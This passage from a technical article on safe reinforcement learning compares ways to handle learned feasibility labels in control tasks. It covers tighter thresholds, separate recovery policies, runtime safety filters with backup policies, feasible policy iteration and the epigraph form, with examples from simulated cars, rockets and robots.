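If dangerous errors cluster in states that training rarely visited, the easiest remedy is to start more episodes there, provided the simulator allows it. Some of the new starting states will be infeasible, and their high multipliers can spread to feasible neighbours. Starting from a wider range of states may therefore reduce dangerous errors but increase wasteful ones.

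Another quick remedy is to label a state feasible only if its safety value is at most $-\epsilon$. This requires a signed $h$ and can shrink the feasible set considerably. For the three cars, Lin and Bansal could guarantee 99.999 percent safety for a set with a volume of 0.56, and accepting 99.974 percent raised the volume to 0.81. For a rocket that had to avoid no-go zones, no threshold gave 99.99 percent safety, so none of the learned set remained.

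They recovered a volume of 0.19 by retraining the value network on the outcomes of rollouts, with more weight on errors that made a state look too safe. This requires a second set of simulations, and testing the new labels requires fresh rollouts. Neither a tighter threshold nor better labels improve the policy. If it crashes from a state that a better policy could save, it will still crash from that state after the label is corrected.

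Training separate policies for feasible and infeasible states changes the behavior and stops large multipliers in infeasible states from distorting actions in feasible ones. Yang and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that uses a learned value to switch between an agile policy and a recovery policy. This approach requires training a second policy, and the switch depends on the same labels that failed the test. The robot may also switch back and forth at the boundary, so both policies have to be tested together in the rollouts.

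### Filtering actions at runtime

A runtime filter leaves the task policy alone until it proposes a dangerous action. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, and $\pi_b$ is the backup policy, the filter chooses

$$a = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if } V\big(f(s,\pi_{\text{task}}(s))\big) \le 0\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $V$ satisfies the two verified conditions for $\pi_b$ and the model is exact, a system that starts in the set never leaves it, however bad the task policy is. This is because any action that passes the check leads to a state in the set, and the second condition guarantees that the backup action does too.

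The backup has to be the policy for which $V$ was learned. Filtering RCRL's policy through its own safety critic therefore achieves little, because when an action fails the critic's test, the only backup for which $V$ was learned is the policy that produced the action. A separate policy trained for safety, with its own critic, solves this.

Clement and colleagues tested a filter on the simulated race car, with random obstacles and a steering delay. The task controller collided in all five runs, the backup in four and the filtered controller in none. Five collision-free runs only show that the collision rate is below 45 percent at 95 percent confidence, though the difference from the task controller is unlikely to be chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate, because the filtered car braked whenever its predicted state lay outside the certified set, and Clement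 and colleagues describe braking only for that version. The filter overrode the task controller 58 percent of the time on average. They also drove a real model car with the filter past six obstacles on a track that was new to it.

Nobody has a compact model of $f$ for camera images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses a critic that takes the action as an input, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state. When the critic rejects an action, the filter samples alternatives from a safety policy and from small changes to the rejected action, then picks the acceptable one closest to the original. This worked better overall than using the safety policy's first suggestion. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one filter on four two-armed robots and report fewer collisions on a fifth that the filter was not trained on. Such filters handle far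 larger inputs than the verified ones, but they have no proof, so they still need the rollout test.

### Replacing the multiplier

When the multipliers cause problems, one can train without them by using feasible policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it with two rules. Inside the current policy's feasible set, the new policy maximizes reward among the actions that keep the next state in the set. Outside the set, it ignores reward and minimizes the safety value of the next state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the values are exact, the feasible set never shrinks, because a policy that stays within a set of safe states is safe starting from any state in that set.

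In the double integrator example, the feasible set of the policy that brakes at 0.25 has an area of about 30. The rule for states outside the set selects full braking, and with small time steps a single round expands the set to its full area of 42.

*Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang et al., 2024) adds a goal. They point out that identifying the feasible set takes a long time and that many states in it never lead to the goal. They define a function that equals $\gamma^n$ if the policy safely reaches the goal in $n$ steps, $-\gamma^n$ if it violates the constraint after $n$ steps, before reaching the goal, and 0 if it does neither. Inside the set where the function is positive, the policy maximizes reward without leaving. They report better sample efficiency than their baselines on a grid world, two classical control tasks and Safety Gym, with comparable or better performance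 and no loss of safety.

They also state that this set never shrinks in deterministic problems, but the argument for safety is not enough when the policy must also reach a goal. Suppose the old policy goes straight to the goal from either of two states, but moving back and forth between them earns more reward. Both moves stay in the set, so the new policy alternates forever and never reaches the goal. To prevent this, the reward has to favor reaching the goal.

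Feasible policy iteration needs accurate learned labels in every round, because they decide which rule applies. With continuous actions, keeping the next state in the set is still a constrained problem, so the method also needs a way to enforce that constraint.

The epigraph form removes the multiplier by turning the objective into a second constraint. It introduces a number $z$, an upper limit on the negative return, and solves

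$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi \max\{V_h^\pi(s),\ -V^\pi(s) - z\} \le 0.$$

For a given $z$, the policy reduces whichever of the two terms is larger. In the earlier one-decision problem with $b = 1$, the solution is $z = -3$, where $a = 1$ makes both terms zero. With $b = -1$, no $z$ satisfies the constraint, but when $z$ is large the safety term is larger, so the policy takes $a = 0$, which gives the smallest possible violation. Neither case requires a multiplier or a cap, and neither term gets a weight in the hundreds.

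So and Fan used this form in 2023 to stabilize systems while avoiding unsafe states. Ganai and colleagues list So and Fan's method as model-free, for deterministic dynamics, with results for up to 17 state variables. A drawback is that the policy and the critics need $z$ as an extra input and have to work for a whole range of its values. Running the policy requires searching for the right $z$ at the starting state and updating it to $(z + r)/\gamma$ after every reward $r$. Errors in the safety critic where its value is near zero also lead to the wrong $z$, so the labels need the same rollout test as before.
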